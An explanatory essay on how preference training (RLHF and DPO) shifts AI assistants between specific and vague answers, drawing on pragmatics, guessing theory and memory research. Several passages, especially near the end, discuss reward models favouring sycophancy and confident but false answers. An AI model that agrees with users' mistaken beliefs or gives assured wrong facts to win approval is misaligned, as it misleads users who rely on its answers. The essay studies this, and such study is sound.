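# How preference training shifts the balance between specific and vague answers

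## Specificity, certainty and how preference training works

Preference training is now one of several stages in making an AI assistant. Developers collect judgements, from people or other language models, of which of two answers to the same request is better, then adjust the assistant to give more answers of the preferred kind. The best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), came to wide attention with ChatGPT. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* places preference training between fine-tuning on example answers, which teaches a model the question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics. Preference training handles what developers find hard to write down as rules, including how specific and certain an answer should be.

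Preference training could push a model toward either vague or specific answers. Graders may punish the errors they can see. A wrong date is easy to catch and a broad statement is hard to fault, so a model trained on the graders' verdicts would learn to give safe generalities. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), a study of the models that do the grading, suggests that such models might favor vague answers for this reason. Alternatively, graders may reward answers that sound expert, in which case the model would learn to give exact figures in an assured tone. The paper makes a similar suggestion about jargon, which can give an impression of expertise without making an answer more useful. Both explanations are conjectures, because the study measures the graders' biases and looks for traces of them in training data but does not test why they arose.

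Whether preference training favors specific or vague answers depends largely on what the grader can check. A grader who has the right date will mark down a wrong one, but a grader working from memory has no particular reason to choose a vague answer over a precise, fluent one.

### Four answers about a museum

Suppose a user wants to know when a small local museum opened. Here are four things an assistant might reply.

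| | Plain statement | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | "It opened in 1923" | "I think it opened in 1923" |
| Vague | "It opened in the early twentieth century" | "It may have opened in the early twentieth century" |

The rows differ in specificity, meaning how many possibilities the content of the answer rules out. "1923" rules out every other year, while "the early twentieth century" leaves thirty or so standing. The columns differ in the certainty that the wording expresses. "I think" and "may have" are hedges, which lower it. A certainty marker such as "I am sure" would raise it above the level of a plain statement. (Linguists reserve "vague" for words with borderline cases, such as "tall"; research on AI assistants tends to use it for low specificity, which is the sense that matters for this question.)

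Specificity and certainty need separate scales. A single scale from timid to bold would run from the bottom right of the table to the top left and leave out the other two corners. For example, "It opened in the early twentieth century" sounds certain but is vague enough to be very hard to prove wrong. If training pushed a model toward that answer, researchers would correctly find greater confidence if they counted hedges and less specificity if they measured content.

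For dates, at least, specificity is easy to put a number on. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, start from a window of 1,000 years and work out how much of it an answer eliminates, on a logarithmic scale that runs from 0 for the whole millennium to 1 for a single day:

$$G = \frac{\log(1000/w)}{\log(1000 \times 365)}$$

where $w$ is the width in years of the interval that the answer leaves open. A century scores about 0.18, a decade 0.36 and a year 0.54. Hedges do not enter the formula at all, so "I think it opened in 1923" gets the same 0.54 as the plain version.

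A hedge also doesn't show which part of a claim is in doubt. In Ellinger and Groh's example, "probably March 10, 1879", the uncertainty might concern the day, the month or the year. In their illustration, a model's repeated guesses at Einstein's birthday disagree about the day and month but all fall in 1879. Answering "1879" keeps only what the guesses have in common. Ellinger and Groh argue that models often supply a day or a city when they can reliably support only a year or a country.

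This affects calibration, the agreement between the certainty an assistant expresses and how often its answers are right. An assistant that states opening years flatly and gets four in ten of them right is overconfident. It could fix this by adding "I think" to every year. It could also keep the flat tone and give decades instead, because a decade is easier to get right. Results from Ellinger and Groh show how much the second fix can help. Ministral 3 3B, a small open model, gave acceptable birth and death dates for famous people 38% of the time. When the researchers cut the same answers back to the year, the figure rose to 75%. Some of that rise comes from their scoring rule, which counts a full date as wrong if the reference source records only a year. Still, much of the model's apparent ignorance came from giving answers more specific than its knowledge supported, and this could be corrected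 without hedging.

Length is a third property, and it is easily confused with the other two. The museum answer could run to a paragraph about the founder, the building and the town council without getting any closer to a year. Longer answers often carry finer detail, though. Ellinger and Groh found that an automatic measure of granularity matched human judgements better once they added word count to it, although longer answers were not always finer-grained. People studying graders can therefore mistake a preference for long answers for a preference for specific ones. Hedging is also tied to length, but only slightly, since "I think" adds two words to an answer.

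### From pairs of answers to a trained model

Lambert gives a before-and-after example. Llama 3.1 405B, which has had only its initial training on text, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name and then a long run of stray web-page text. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that has also been through preference training and other later stages, names Bush and adds the exact dates his presidency began and ended, which nobody had asked for. The second answer is more specific, but one example involving several training stages can't show that preference training caused the difference.

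Preference training starts with a model that can already hold a conversation. Developers sample two answers from it for each of many prompts, and graders choose between them. The data include each choice but not the reason for it. If a grader picks "It opened in 1923" over "I think it opened in 1923", the record is the same whether the grader liked the confidence, liked the brevity or chose at random.

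To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x, y)$, and makes the chance that a grader prefers one answer to another depend on the gap between their scores:

$$P(\text{grader prefers } y_1 \text{ to } y_2) = \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}, \qquad d = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

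Equal scores mean an even split. A gap of 2 means the higher-scoring answer wins about 88% of the time. Lambert points out that only differences count, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. Inverting the formula gives the gap for any observed split, $r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, where $p$ is the share of graders who choose the first answer.

Developers then train a reward model, which is typically a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number instead of text. Training minimizes $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all the pairs, which pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's. The trained model can score answers that no grader has seen. Each score covers the whole answer, so it combines precision, tone, length and truth (as far as the graders could judge it).

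In the last step the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left to itself this goes wrong, so developers charge the model for drifting away from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the set of probabilities that the assistant in training gives to possible answers, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same for the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets are, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for that difference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, and without a penalty the assistant can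 end up giving only a single high-scoring answer.

This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each answer's new probability is its starting probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divided by $Z(x)$, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. A small $\beta$ weakens the penalty for moving away from the starting probabilities, so the reward dominates.

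Rafailov and colleagues noticed that this solution makes the separate reward model unnecessary. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels as soon as the Bradley–Terry formula compares two answers. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), therefore trains the assistant straight from the pairs, with $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one:

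$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\rho(y)$ is the factor by which training has so far changed an answer's probability, and training minimizes the expression over all the pairs. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, most strongly for pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. DPO is simpler to run than RLHF, but under the Bradley–Terry assumption both have the same optimum, so the arithmetic below applies to both.

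### How a slight lean becomes a strong habit

Suppose graders choose plain answers over hedged ones 55 times in 100, with everything else about the answers equal. The reward gap is then $\ln(55/45)$, about 0.20. Suppose also that the starting model hedges on 30% of its tries at the museum question, and that $\beta$ is 0.05. At the optimum, the odds of hedging shrink by a factor of $e^{0.20/0.05}$, or about 55 (unrelated to the 55 in 100 above). Odds of 30 to 70 become less than 1 to 100, so the hedging rate drops to about 0.8%, even though graders preferred the hedged answer 45% of the time.

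The result is very sensitive to $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | Odds of hedging shrink by a factor of | Hedging rate, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 0.8% |

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) note in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, and that at a $\beta$ of 0.001 there is in effect one answer left. The value of $\beta$ means little without the scale of the rewards. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) explains that multiplying every reward by some number has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by it. The table assumes the Bradley–Terry scale, where the gap between two answers' rewards is the log-odds that graders choose one over the other. If a developer halved all the rewards and kept $\beta$ at 0.05, the results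 would match the table's 0.1 row.

None of the rows shows 45%, the share of comparisons that the hedged answer won. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that the optimum need not match the graders' proportions, even if the reward model captures their preferences perfectly. A match is guaranteed only when $\beta$ is 1 and the starting model gives the competing answers equal probability, which real language models do not do. With no penalty, a 51-to-49 split would be enough to make the majority's answer the only one. They say that stopping training early reduces the effect but leaves the target skewed.

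The same arithmetic applies to specificity. In this example, the starting model gives the four museum answers equally often. Graders still prefer plain wording 55 to 45, and they separately prefer vague content by the same margin because they have caught wrong years before. With $\beta$ at 0.05, "It opened in the early twentieth century" ends up with about 96% of the probability. If graders instead prefer the exact year by that margin, "It opened in 1923" gets the 96%. Hedges nearly disappear in both cases, so deciding between the two expectations requires measuring how specific the content is as well as how much hedging falls.

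"Everything else equal" is a big assumption, mainly because plain answers are sometimes clearly wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out what happens when the answers of one type vary in quality. The paper is about sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, but the algebra holds for any property that an answer either has or lacks. Under light training pressure, the average reward gap between the two types determines which one training favors, so a few heavy losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose nine in ten plain answers beat the hedged one 60 to 40, and the tenth contains a glaring error and loses 99 to 1. Plain answers win 54% of comparisons overall, but the average reward gap is about −0.09, which favors the hedged answer.

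That reversal is fragile. At $\beta = 1$ the optimum already favors plain answers again, because training can discard the howler and keep the other nine. It can do this only if the model can tell the howler from the rest. On a question about an obscure museum, the model may have no way to do so, and then training acts on the average and the punished errors count in full. This is probably the strongest argument for expecting safe generalities, and it applies specifically to the questions where the model knows least.

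The effect of preference training also depends on the starting model. Shapira and colleagues show that a modest reward gap changes little when the model almost never or almost always hedges. When two answers earn the same reward, training leaves their relative odds unchanged, so a habit from earlier stages can survive. Graders may also reinforce such habits. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators favor text to which the untrained model already assigns high probability, even when choosing between equally correct answers. That would favor the most conventional of the four museum answers, which may not be the vaguest.

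Real training does not reach the optimum. Reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons, and developers stop training long before that point, so the 0.8% figure shows the direction in which training pushes rather than a predicted hedging rate. An experiment by Shapira and colleagues gives some support for that direction. They sorted prompts by whether public reward models scored agreement with a user's false belief above correction, then sampled several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As they sampled more answers, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward models favored it and fell on the others. The 55-to-45 split is invented, but researchers have measured how real raters treat hedges, and others have counted hedges in models' answers before and after training.

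## How a cooperative speaker chooses how much to say

People who grade answers have spent their lives asking other people questions, and they bring expectations about how much detail a reply should contain. The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of these expectations in "Logic and Conversation" (1975). He treated conversation as a form of cooperation and described the rules, or maxims, that speakers follow and expect others to follow.

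Under the maxim of Quantity, speakers should be as informative as the exchange requires, and no more. Under the maxim of Quality, they should not say what they believe is false or lack adequate evidence for. A speaker who is asked when the museum opened, and knows it was 1923, can satisfy both maxims by saying so. But if the speaker only half remembers the date, the maxims conflict, because a more precise answer is more useful but also more likely to be wrong.

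A lucky guess still violates Grice's maxim of Quality, because the speaker lacks adequate evidence for it. In *On the Optimality of Vagueness*, Égré, Spector and colleagues (2021) imagine a guest who never managed to count the 77 people at a party. The answer "exactly 77" would be true only by luck, while "between 2 and 97" would be safe but almost useless. Grice did not say how much risk of error a given amount of information is worth, but later models quantify this trade-off.

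### The Rational Speech Acts model

Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced the Rational Speech Acts model in 2012. It treats conversation as speakers and listeners reasoning about each other, and Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, build it up in three layers. At the bottom is a literal listener, $L_0$, who believes exactly what the words say:

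$$P_{L_0}(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\, T(u,s)$$

$s$ is a possible state of the world, $u$ is an utterance, and $P(s)$ is how likely the listener thought $s$ was before hearing $u$. $T(u,s)$ is 1 if the utterance is true in that state and 0 if it is false. $\propto$ means that the right-hand side still needs scaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. If a literal listener thought all years equally likely and then hears "the 1920s", they give each of the ten years a probability of one tenth.

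The speaker, $S_1$, knows the true state and picks words by their effect on that listener:

$$P_{S_1}(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log P_{L_0}(s \mid u) - C(u)]\big)$$

The first term in the brackets rewards utterances that lead the listener to the truth. $C(u)$ is the cost of the utterance, such as its length. The number $\alpha$ sets how consistently the speaker picks the best option. At the top, a pragmatic listener, $L_1$, works backward from the speaker's choice:

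$$P_{L_1}(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\, P_{S_1}(u \mid s)$$

Frank and Goodman's original example has three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker may use one word to pick one out. A literal listener who hears "blue" gives each of the two blue objects 50%. But a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits only that object, and with $\alpha = 1$ would say "blue" only a third of the time. A speaker who meant the blue square would say "blue" half the time, because "blue" and "square" each fit two objects. The pragmatic listener takes into account that the speaker didn't say "circle", and so gives the blue square 60% and the blue circle 40%.

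Scontras and colleagues show how the maxims appear in the speaker's rule. If the listener starts with no opinion, the rule becomes a product of three factors:

$$P_{S_1}(u \mid s) \propto T(u,s) \times \left(\frac{1}{N(u)}\right)^{\alpha} \times e^{-\alpha C(u)}$$

$N(u)$ is the number of states in which the utterance is true. The first factor is Quality and the second is Quantity, since an utterance that is true in fewer states gives the listener more information. The third is Manner, Grice's maxim to be brief and clear. Changing $\alpha$ changes how much the speaker cares about information and effort, but a false utterance has probability zero for any $\alpha$.

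This version assumes that the speaker knows the answer. For a partly informed speaker, the model averages over the states that the speaker's evidence leaves open:

$$P_{S_1}(u \mid x) \propto \exp\Big(\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P(s \mid x)}\big[\log P_{L_0}(s \mid u) - C(u)\big]\Big)$$

Here $x$ is what the speaker has observed, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over states, weighted by how likely each is given $x$. Suppose the speaker has read only that the museum opened in the 1920s. If she says "1923", the literal listener gives every other year a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the average is minus infinity too, and she will never say it. She wouldn't say it even if she were 99% sure. In this model a speaker says only what she is certain of, which is a much stricter standard than most people apply in conversation.

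### What the listener learns about the speaker

The partly informed version also explains why a coarse answer sounds like an admission. Take the museum again, with 100 possible years and three things to say, all equally easy. With $\alpha = 1$, the formulas give these probabilities:

| The speaker knows | "1923" | "The 1920s" | "The first half of the century" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The year (1923) | 89% | 9% | 2% |
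| Only the decade | 0% | 83% | 17% |

If a listener initially thinks the two kinds of speaker are equally likely, hearing "the 1920s" should make the listener about 90% sure that the speaker knows only the decade. With $\alpha = 2$ the figure is about 99%. A listener who hears "1923" should be certain that the speaker knows the year. Neither answer mentions what the speaker knows, but the listener can infer it by assuming that cooperative speakers say as much as they know and no more.

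What listeners can conclude from the same words therefore depends on what the speaker knows. Scontras and colleagues describe a speaker who says "John ate some of the pizza". If she has looked in the box, listeners can conclude that some pizza is left. If she has seen only a plate with crumbs on it, they can't, because she would have said "some" even if John had eaten all of it.

A listener can infer from a coarse answer that the speaker doesn't know more only when a finer answer would have been worth giving. A teacher with 29 students may say "around 30" because nobody asked for a head count. Égré and colleagues borrow the example of a runner who can finish a steeplechase in 11 minutes 12 seconds. "Very fast" is more helpful than the exact time to someone who knows nothing about the sport.

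### The value of a guess

People do say "1923" when they aren't certain, and listeners often want them to. Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, offer a theory of these answers in which the speaker trades accuracy against information. A false guess is worth nothing. A true one is worth more the more alternatives it rules out. The expected value of a guess $g$ is

$$V(g) = P(g) \times J^{R(g)}$$

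where $P(g)$ is the speaker's probability that the guess is true and $R(g)$ is the share of possible answers that it rules out. $J$ is a number, 1 or greater, for how much the speaker values information.

Suppose the museum could have opened in any of 100 years. The speaker assigns a probability of 0.40 to 1923, 0.80 to the 1920s and 0.97 to the first half of the century.

| Guess | Chance of being true | Share ruled out | Value at $J=1$ | Value at $J=10$ | Value at $J=10{,}000$ |
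|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1923" | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 3.91 | **3,648** |
| "The 1920s" | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 | **6.35** | 3,185 |
| "The first half of the century" | 0.97 | 0.50 | **0.97** | 3.07 | 97 |

At $J=1$, information has no value, so the speaker chooses the safest of the three guesses. If "some time in the century" were also an option, it would be better still, because it is certain to be true. At $J=10$ the speaker chooses the decade, and at $J=10{,}000$ the year, despite thinking the year is probably wrong. The decade is the best of the three for any $J$ between about 1.6 and 2,200.

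$J$ has no natural unit, so a value in the thousands is not necessarily extreme. In an essay on overconfidence, Dorst and Mandelkern imagine an election in which Joe has a 50% chance of winning, Don has 10% and forty others have 1% each. "Joe will win" seems an ordinary thing to say in this case, but the formula favors it over "Joe or Don" only when $J$ is above 2,000.

The theory also explains why some guesses sound odd. In a 2022 summary of their paper, Dorst and Mandelkern ask where a student will go to law school, given that 38% of applicants with the same offers chose Yale, 30% Harvard, 20% Stanford and 12% NYU. "Yale" and "Yale or Harvard" are natural guesses, but "Yale, Stanford or NYU" sounds odd. It rules out one school, as "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" does, but has a 70% chance of being right instead of 88%, so no value of $J$ can make it the best choice.

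How informative an answer is depends on the question. "Joe will win, and he's bald" is more specific than "Joe will win", but Dorst and Mandelkern point out that if the question is who will win, the added detail rules out no more candidates.

Dorst and Mandelkern use the trade-off to reinterpret a well-known result that is usually attributed to overconfidence. When researchers ask for a range that has a 90% chance of containing some quantity, people's ranges typically contain it only 40% to 60% of the time. But in one experiment, people who had given ten such ranges estimated that about six were correct, which suggests they weren't 90% confident in each one. People also give ranges of similar width whatever level of confidence the researcher asks for. Dorst and Mandelkern conclude that people ignore the unfamiliar request and guess, as they usually do. A range such as "between 3 and 30 guests"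 might be well calibrated, but it is too wide to help someone decide how much food to buy.

One reader of the essay objected that people who understand "90% confidence" and have a reason to be calibrated are still making a mistake if they answer a different question. That seems right, and Dorst partly conceded it. But he replied that most of these studies don't pay people for calibrated ranges, and that a habit that works in conversation may not be worth overriding for a small experimental reward. On either view, a narrow range can come from a wish to be useful or from misplaced certainty, and we can't tell which from its width alone.

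Other accounts compete with the formula. *Better permissible guesses* (Linnemann and Azhar, 2024) proposes a different account of which guesses are acceptable. Quillien et al. (2025) suggest that a guess is a compressed report of the speaker's probabilities, and they test the idea on people who make guesses and people who interpret them. If they are right, a guess should be judged partly by how well a listener can recover what the speaker believed, and an exact year or range can be a poor guess by that standard.

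### When "around 40" beats an exact range

Égré and colleagues argue that approximate words can convey a speaker's uncertainty better than any exact range. They call such words vague in the linguists' sense, meaning that they have no fixed boundary. In their example, a party guest is sure that between 40 and 100 people came, thinks 70 the most likely number, and is 80% confident that the number was between 60 and 80. If she says "between 40 and 100", she is safe but leaves out that she favors 70, while "between 60 and 80" may exclude the true number. She could state her 80% confidence outright, but that would take more words. "Around 70" conveys that she thinks numbers near 70 are most likely, without ruling out 55 or 85.

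To explain how a listener gets all this from one word, they read "around $n$" as "within some distance $y$ of $n$", where the speaker hasn't said what $y$ is. The listener considers every possible $y$:

$$P(x=k \mid \text{around } n) \propto P(x=k) \sum_{i \ge |n-k|} P(y=i)$$

The sum adds the probabilities of all the distances large enough to include $k$. The farther $k$ is from $n$, the fewer of the possible ranges include it, so the listener's beliefs peak at $n$ and fall off on both sides.

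In *Explaining vague language*, Égré and Spector (2024) work through a small example. Attendance at an event is a multiple of ten from 0 to 80, and the listener starts with no opinion about the number. The speaker has ruled out 0 and 80 and thinks 40 is by far the most likely.

| Attendance | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's beliefs | 0 | .01 | .01 | .16 | .64 | .16 | .01 | .01 | 0 |
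| Listener after "between 10 and 70" | 0 | .14 | .14 | .14 | .14 | .14 | .14 | .14 | 0 |
| Listener after "around 40" | .04 | .08 | .12 | .16 | .20 | .16 | .12 | .08 | .04 |

They measure the gap between the two people's beliefs with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appears in the penalty term of preference training:

$$D = \sum_k P_{\text{speaker}}(k)\, \log \frac{P_{\text{speaker}}(k)}{P_{\text{listener}}(k)}$$

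A smaller divergence means that the listener's beliefs are closer to the speaker's. "Between 10 and 70" leaves a divergence of 0.89 and "around 40" leaves 0.65, so the approximate phrase does better, even though it allows the two values that the speaker had ruled out.

The speaker doesn't choose "between 30 and 50", which covers 96% of what the speaker believes, because it would lead the listener to rule out four values that the speaker still thinks possible, making the divergence infinite. If the speaker dropped those four unlikely values and scaled up the rest, the divergence would be 0.23 for "between 30 and 50" and 0.82 for "around 40", making the exact range much the better choice. The advantage of "around" here therefore depends on the last 4% of the speaker's belief and a rule that forbids excluding any of it. Égré and Spector claim only that such cases exist, which the example does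 establish. They also leave explicit probabilities such as "40, with 64% confidence" out of the comparison because they are cumbersome to say.

"Around 1923" may be the best answer for someone who strongly suspects 1923 but can't exclude 1919 or 1931. But its specificity is hard to measure, because Ellinger and Groh's formula uses the width of the range an answer allows, and "around 1923" doesn't specify a definite range.

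### Lipman's objection

The economist Barton Lipman argued in *Why Is Language Vague?* (2009) that vagueness can't be useful between people who want the same thing. As Égré and Spector explain his argument, Lipman counts a language as vague if a speaker sometimes describes the same observation with one word and sometimes with another. Suppose people come in three heights, 180, 185 and 190 centimeters, and the only words are "short" and "tall". A vague speaker calls people of 180 "short" and people of 190 "tall", and tosses a coin to choose the word for people of 185.

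The coin toss can't help if speaker and listener are already doing as well as they can given each other's habits. If "short" is the better word for 185, the speaker should always use it, and the same goes for "tall". If the two are equally good, the speaker loses nothing by settling on one. So for every arrangement with a coin toss, there is one without it that works at least as well. Lipman extended the argument to speakers who can't judge height exactly. They have a set of probabilities about the height, and the best language would have a fixed word for each set.

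Égré and Spector accept Lipman's proof but reject his definition of vagueness. They argue that a word is vague because of what it means, while Lipman's theorem is about how consistently people use it. Their speaker says "around 40" every time she holds the beliefs in the table, so her language is precise by Lipman's definition, even though "around" has no fixed boundary. By the same definition, a mathematician's language is vague if she writes "$x \le y$" on some days and "$y \ge x$" on others, although both express the same exact claim.

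Their reply is convincing within its scope, but the dispute has little bearing on specificity. "Taller than 185 centimeters" is coarse but has a sharp boundary, and Lipman did not object to it. The theorem gives no reason to avoid answering "the 1920s". Both sides also assume that speaker and listener share a goal, which can fail when a speaker answers to win a grader's approval.

### What people do when they answer from memory

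Memory researchers have tested how people make this choice. Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002), in *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, gave students in Haifa 40 general-knowledge questions with numerical answers. The students answered each question twice, once with a narrow range or exact figure and once with a range about five times as wide on average. For the date of the fall of the Berlin Wall, for example, they gave a 2-year range and a 10-year range. They then imagined testifying as experts before a government committee and chose which of their two answers to submit for each question.

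The students submitted the precise answer 41% of the time. They tended to submit the precise answers that were more likely to be right. Those were correct 50% of the time, while the ones they held back would have been correct only 21% of the time. In a second experiment, students also rated their confidence in each answer and chose the precise version 30% of the time. Their confidence in the precise answer was enough to predict 81% of the choices. But they overestimated their accuracy, putting the average chance of a precise answer being right at 45% when the true figure was 28%.

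In the third experiment, students earned 1 shekel for a correct coarse answer and lost 1 for any error. A correct precise answer earned 2 shekels on half the questions and 5 on the other half. The higher reward raised the share of precise answers from 19% to 29% (24% overall). Goldsmith and colleagues estimated that students had to be 74% sure to risk a precise answer under the low reward, but only 58% sure under the high one. Because students took more risk under the high reward, only 45% of the precise answers they submitted were right, compared with 65% under the low reward.

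Under Dorst and Mandelkern's formula, a speaker choosing between two answers weighs the ratio of their probabilities against how much more the precise one rules out. Goldsmith and colleagues tested a rule of this kind against a simpler one, in which people give the precise answer whenever they are sure enough of it, regardless of the alternative. In the paid experiment, the simple rule matched about 90% of choices and the ratio rule 76%. Students were slightly more inclined to give the precise answer when they were more confident in the coarse one, which is the opposite of what weighing the two would produce. The test was rough because it allowed each person only one cutoff ratio at each reward level, although the questions differed in how much detail the precise answer added. Still, the formula probably describes which guesses make sense better than it describes how people arrive at them.

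Real speakers aren't limited to two ranges and can keep widening an answer until it is safe. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008), in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, proposed that speakers also have a second threshold, a minimum level of informativeness, which conflicts with the first when they know little. With only the first threshold, someone who knew almost nothing about when Disney's *Snow White* came out would say "between 1880 and 1970". Ackerman and Goldsmith suspected that people would refuse to give such a useless answer.

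Ackerman and Goldsmith let 24 students answer 40 questions with an exact number or any range they liked, and asked them to be as helpful as possible to a friend. Half of the questions were moderately hard and half were very hard. Although the students could have been equally accurate on both halves by giving wider ranges on the very hard questions, they got 63% of the moderate questions right and only 37% of the very hard ones. They knew their answers to the very hard questions were less reliable, since their average confidence was 60% on those and 71% on the moderate ones. Ackerman and Goldsmith also estimated each student's usual confidence threshold from the pattern of the ratings. Students gave answers with confidence below their threshold 27% of the time on moderate questions and 45% of the time on very hard ones. A second way of estimating the threshold gave higher rates, 35% and 56%,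 but a similar gap.

Ackerman and Goldsmith tested whether the students were using the confidence rating as a hedge, giving a narrow range and then expressing their doubt through the rating. They repeated the experiment with 24 other students and no ratings. If the ratings had been a hedge, these students should have given wider ranges, but their ranges were about as wide as before and about as often right.

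Another experiment showed that knowledge was responsible, not some peculiarity of the very hard questions. All 40 questions were very hard this time, but students first read short texts that happened to contain the answers to half of them. Answers fell below the threshold 25% of the time on those questions and 45% on the rest.

Students' answers changed a lot when Ackerman and Goldsmith let them say "don't know." Students used the option for 45% of the very hard questions and 30% of the moderate ones. The rate of answers below the threshold fell to 20% on the very hard questions and 15% on the moderate ones. But accuracy on the very hard questions only rose from 37% without the option to 39% with it, because students were still far too confident in the answers they kept.

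Another explanation for the low-confidence answers is that giving detail one doubts may be the best choice available. The guessing formula sets no minimum level of confidence. At $J=10$, a speaker whose chance of being right is 0.10 for the year, 0.40 for the decade (down from 0.80) and 0.85 for the half-century should still say "the 1920s". The experiments can't fully separate this explanation from a conflict between two thresholds, but on both accounts people who know little don't fall back entirely on safe generalities.

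How broad an answer people will accept depends on what the speaker ought to know. In preliminary tests, Israeli students accepted a 30-year range for the year Franklin Roosevelt was first elected. They rejected an equally wide range for the year David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, immigrated, because every Israeli high-school student learns that date. An expert who gives a broad answer may therefore seem less competent than a layman who gives the same one.

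Ackerman and Goldsmith base their explanation for this partly on the work of the psychologists Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster, who found that people value very wide estimates less. A speaker who gives a uselessly broad answer looks ignorant at once, whereas a wrong date may be discovered much later or never. A grader who cannot check the date will usually never discover the error.

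## What changes when the speaker is rewarded for approval

A Rational Speech Acts speaker chooses words for their effect on a listener's beliefs, while preference training rewards an assistant for a grader's approval. *Language Models are Bounded Pragmatic Speakers* (Nguyen, 2023) showed that the mathematics is nearly the same in both cases. The small difference allows an assistant to be rewarded for giving a confident but wrong date.

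### The reward model in the listener's place

Nguyen describes a speaker who can't consider every possible sentence. The speaker has habits of speech, which suggest plausible sentences, and a mental model of the listener, which predicts how each one will be received. The probability of saying a sentence is proportional to the product of the two. RLHF has the same parts: the starting model suggests answers and the reward model predicts the reaction. The Rational Speech Acts speaker and the RLHF optimum line up factor by factor:

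$$P_{S_1}(u \mid s) \propto e^{-\alpha C(u)} \times P_{L_0}(s \mid u)^{\alpha}$$

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \times e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In the first factor, an answer that the starting model rarely gives corresponds to a costly utterance. In the second, the reward $r$ replaces the logarithm of the listener's probability, and $1/\beta$ replaces $\alpha$. If a reward model returned the log-probability that a literal listener would assign to the museum's true opening year, RLHF would produce a Rational Speech Acts speaker.

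In *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020) proved that the Rational Speech Acts speaker maximizes the randomness of its word choice plus $\alpha$ times the average usefulness of what it says. RLHF would have exactly this objective if the starting model gave every answer equal probability, because the penalty for drifting from the starting model would then be a penalty for lost randomness.

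Real starting models use some utterances much more often than others, so RLHF more closely resembles a variant that Zaslavsky and colleagues propose, which also weights each utterance by how often the speaker uses it overall. On data from a game in which people guess which object a speaker means, the variant's predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.97, compared with 0.98 for the original. The variant still differs from RLHF because it updates those overall frequencies as speaker and listener adapt to each other, while the RLHF formula keeps the starting model fixed.

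### A listener who need not learn the truth

The true state of the world, $s$, appears in the speaker's formula but not in the assistant's. The reward depends only on the prompt and the answer, and neither establishes when the museum opened. "1923" therefore gets the same score whether the museum opened in 1923 or 1931, unless the graders, and the reward model fitted to their choices, can tell the difference. A Rational Speech Acts speaker never says anything false, but how often an assistant at the RLHF optimum gives a false answer depends on how good that answer looks.

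In Nguyen's version, the listener infers the speaker's intention, such as "write a concise, faithful summary". A high reward means that the answer looks like a successful attempt at the task, but such an answer can still leave the listener misinformed. The reward is also a single number, and Nguyen points out that a model can't tell from a score of 6 out of 10 whether its summary should be shorter or more accurate. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) tries to separate the goals behind a trained model's answers, using a model of polite speech in which speakers balance being informative against social goals and how they come across.

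Graders catch some errors and punish them, and truth influences the reward to the extent that they do. DeVilling (2025) therefore goes too far in *The Polite Liar* when he argues that human preferences reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, so truth has no influence on training. He compares the resulting assistant to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's bullshitter, who is indifferent to whether what he says is true.

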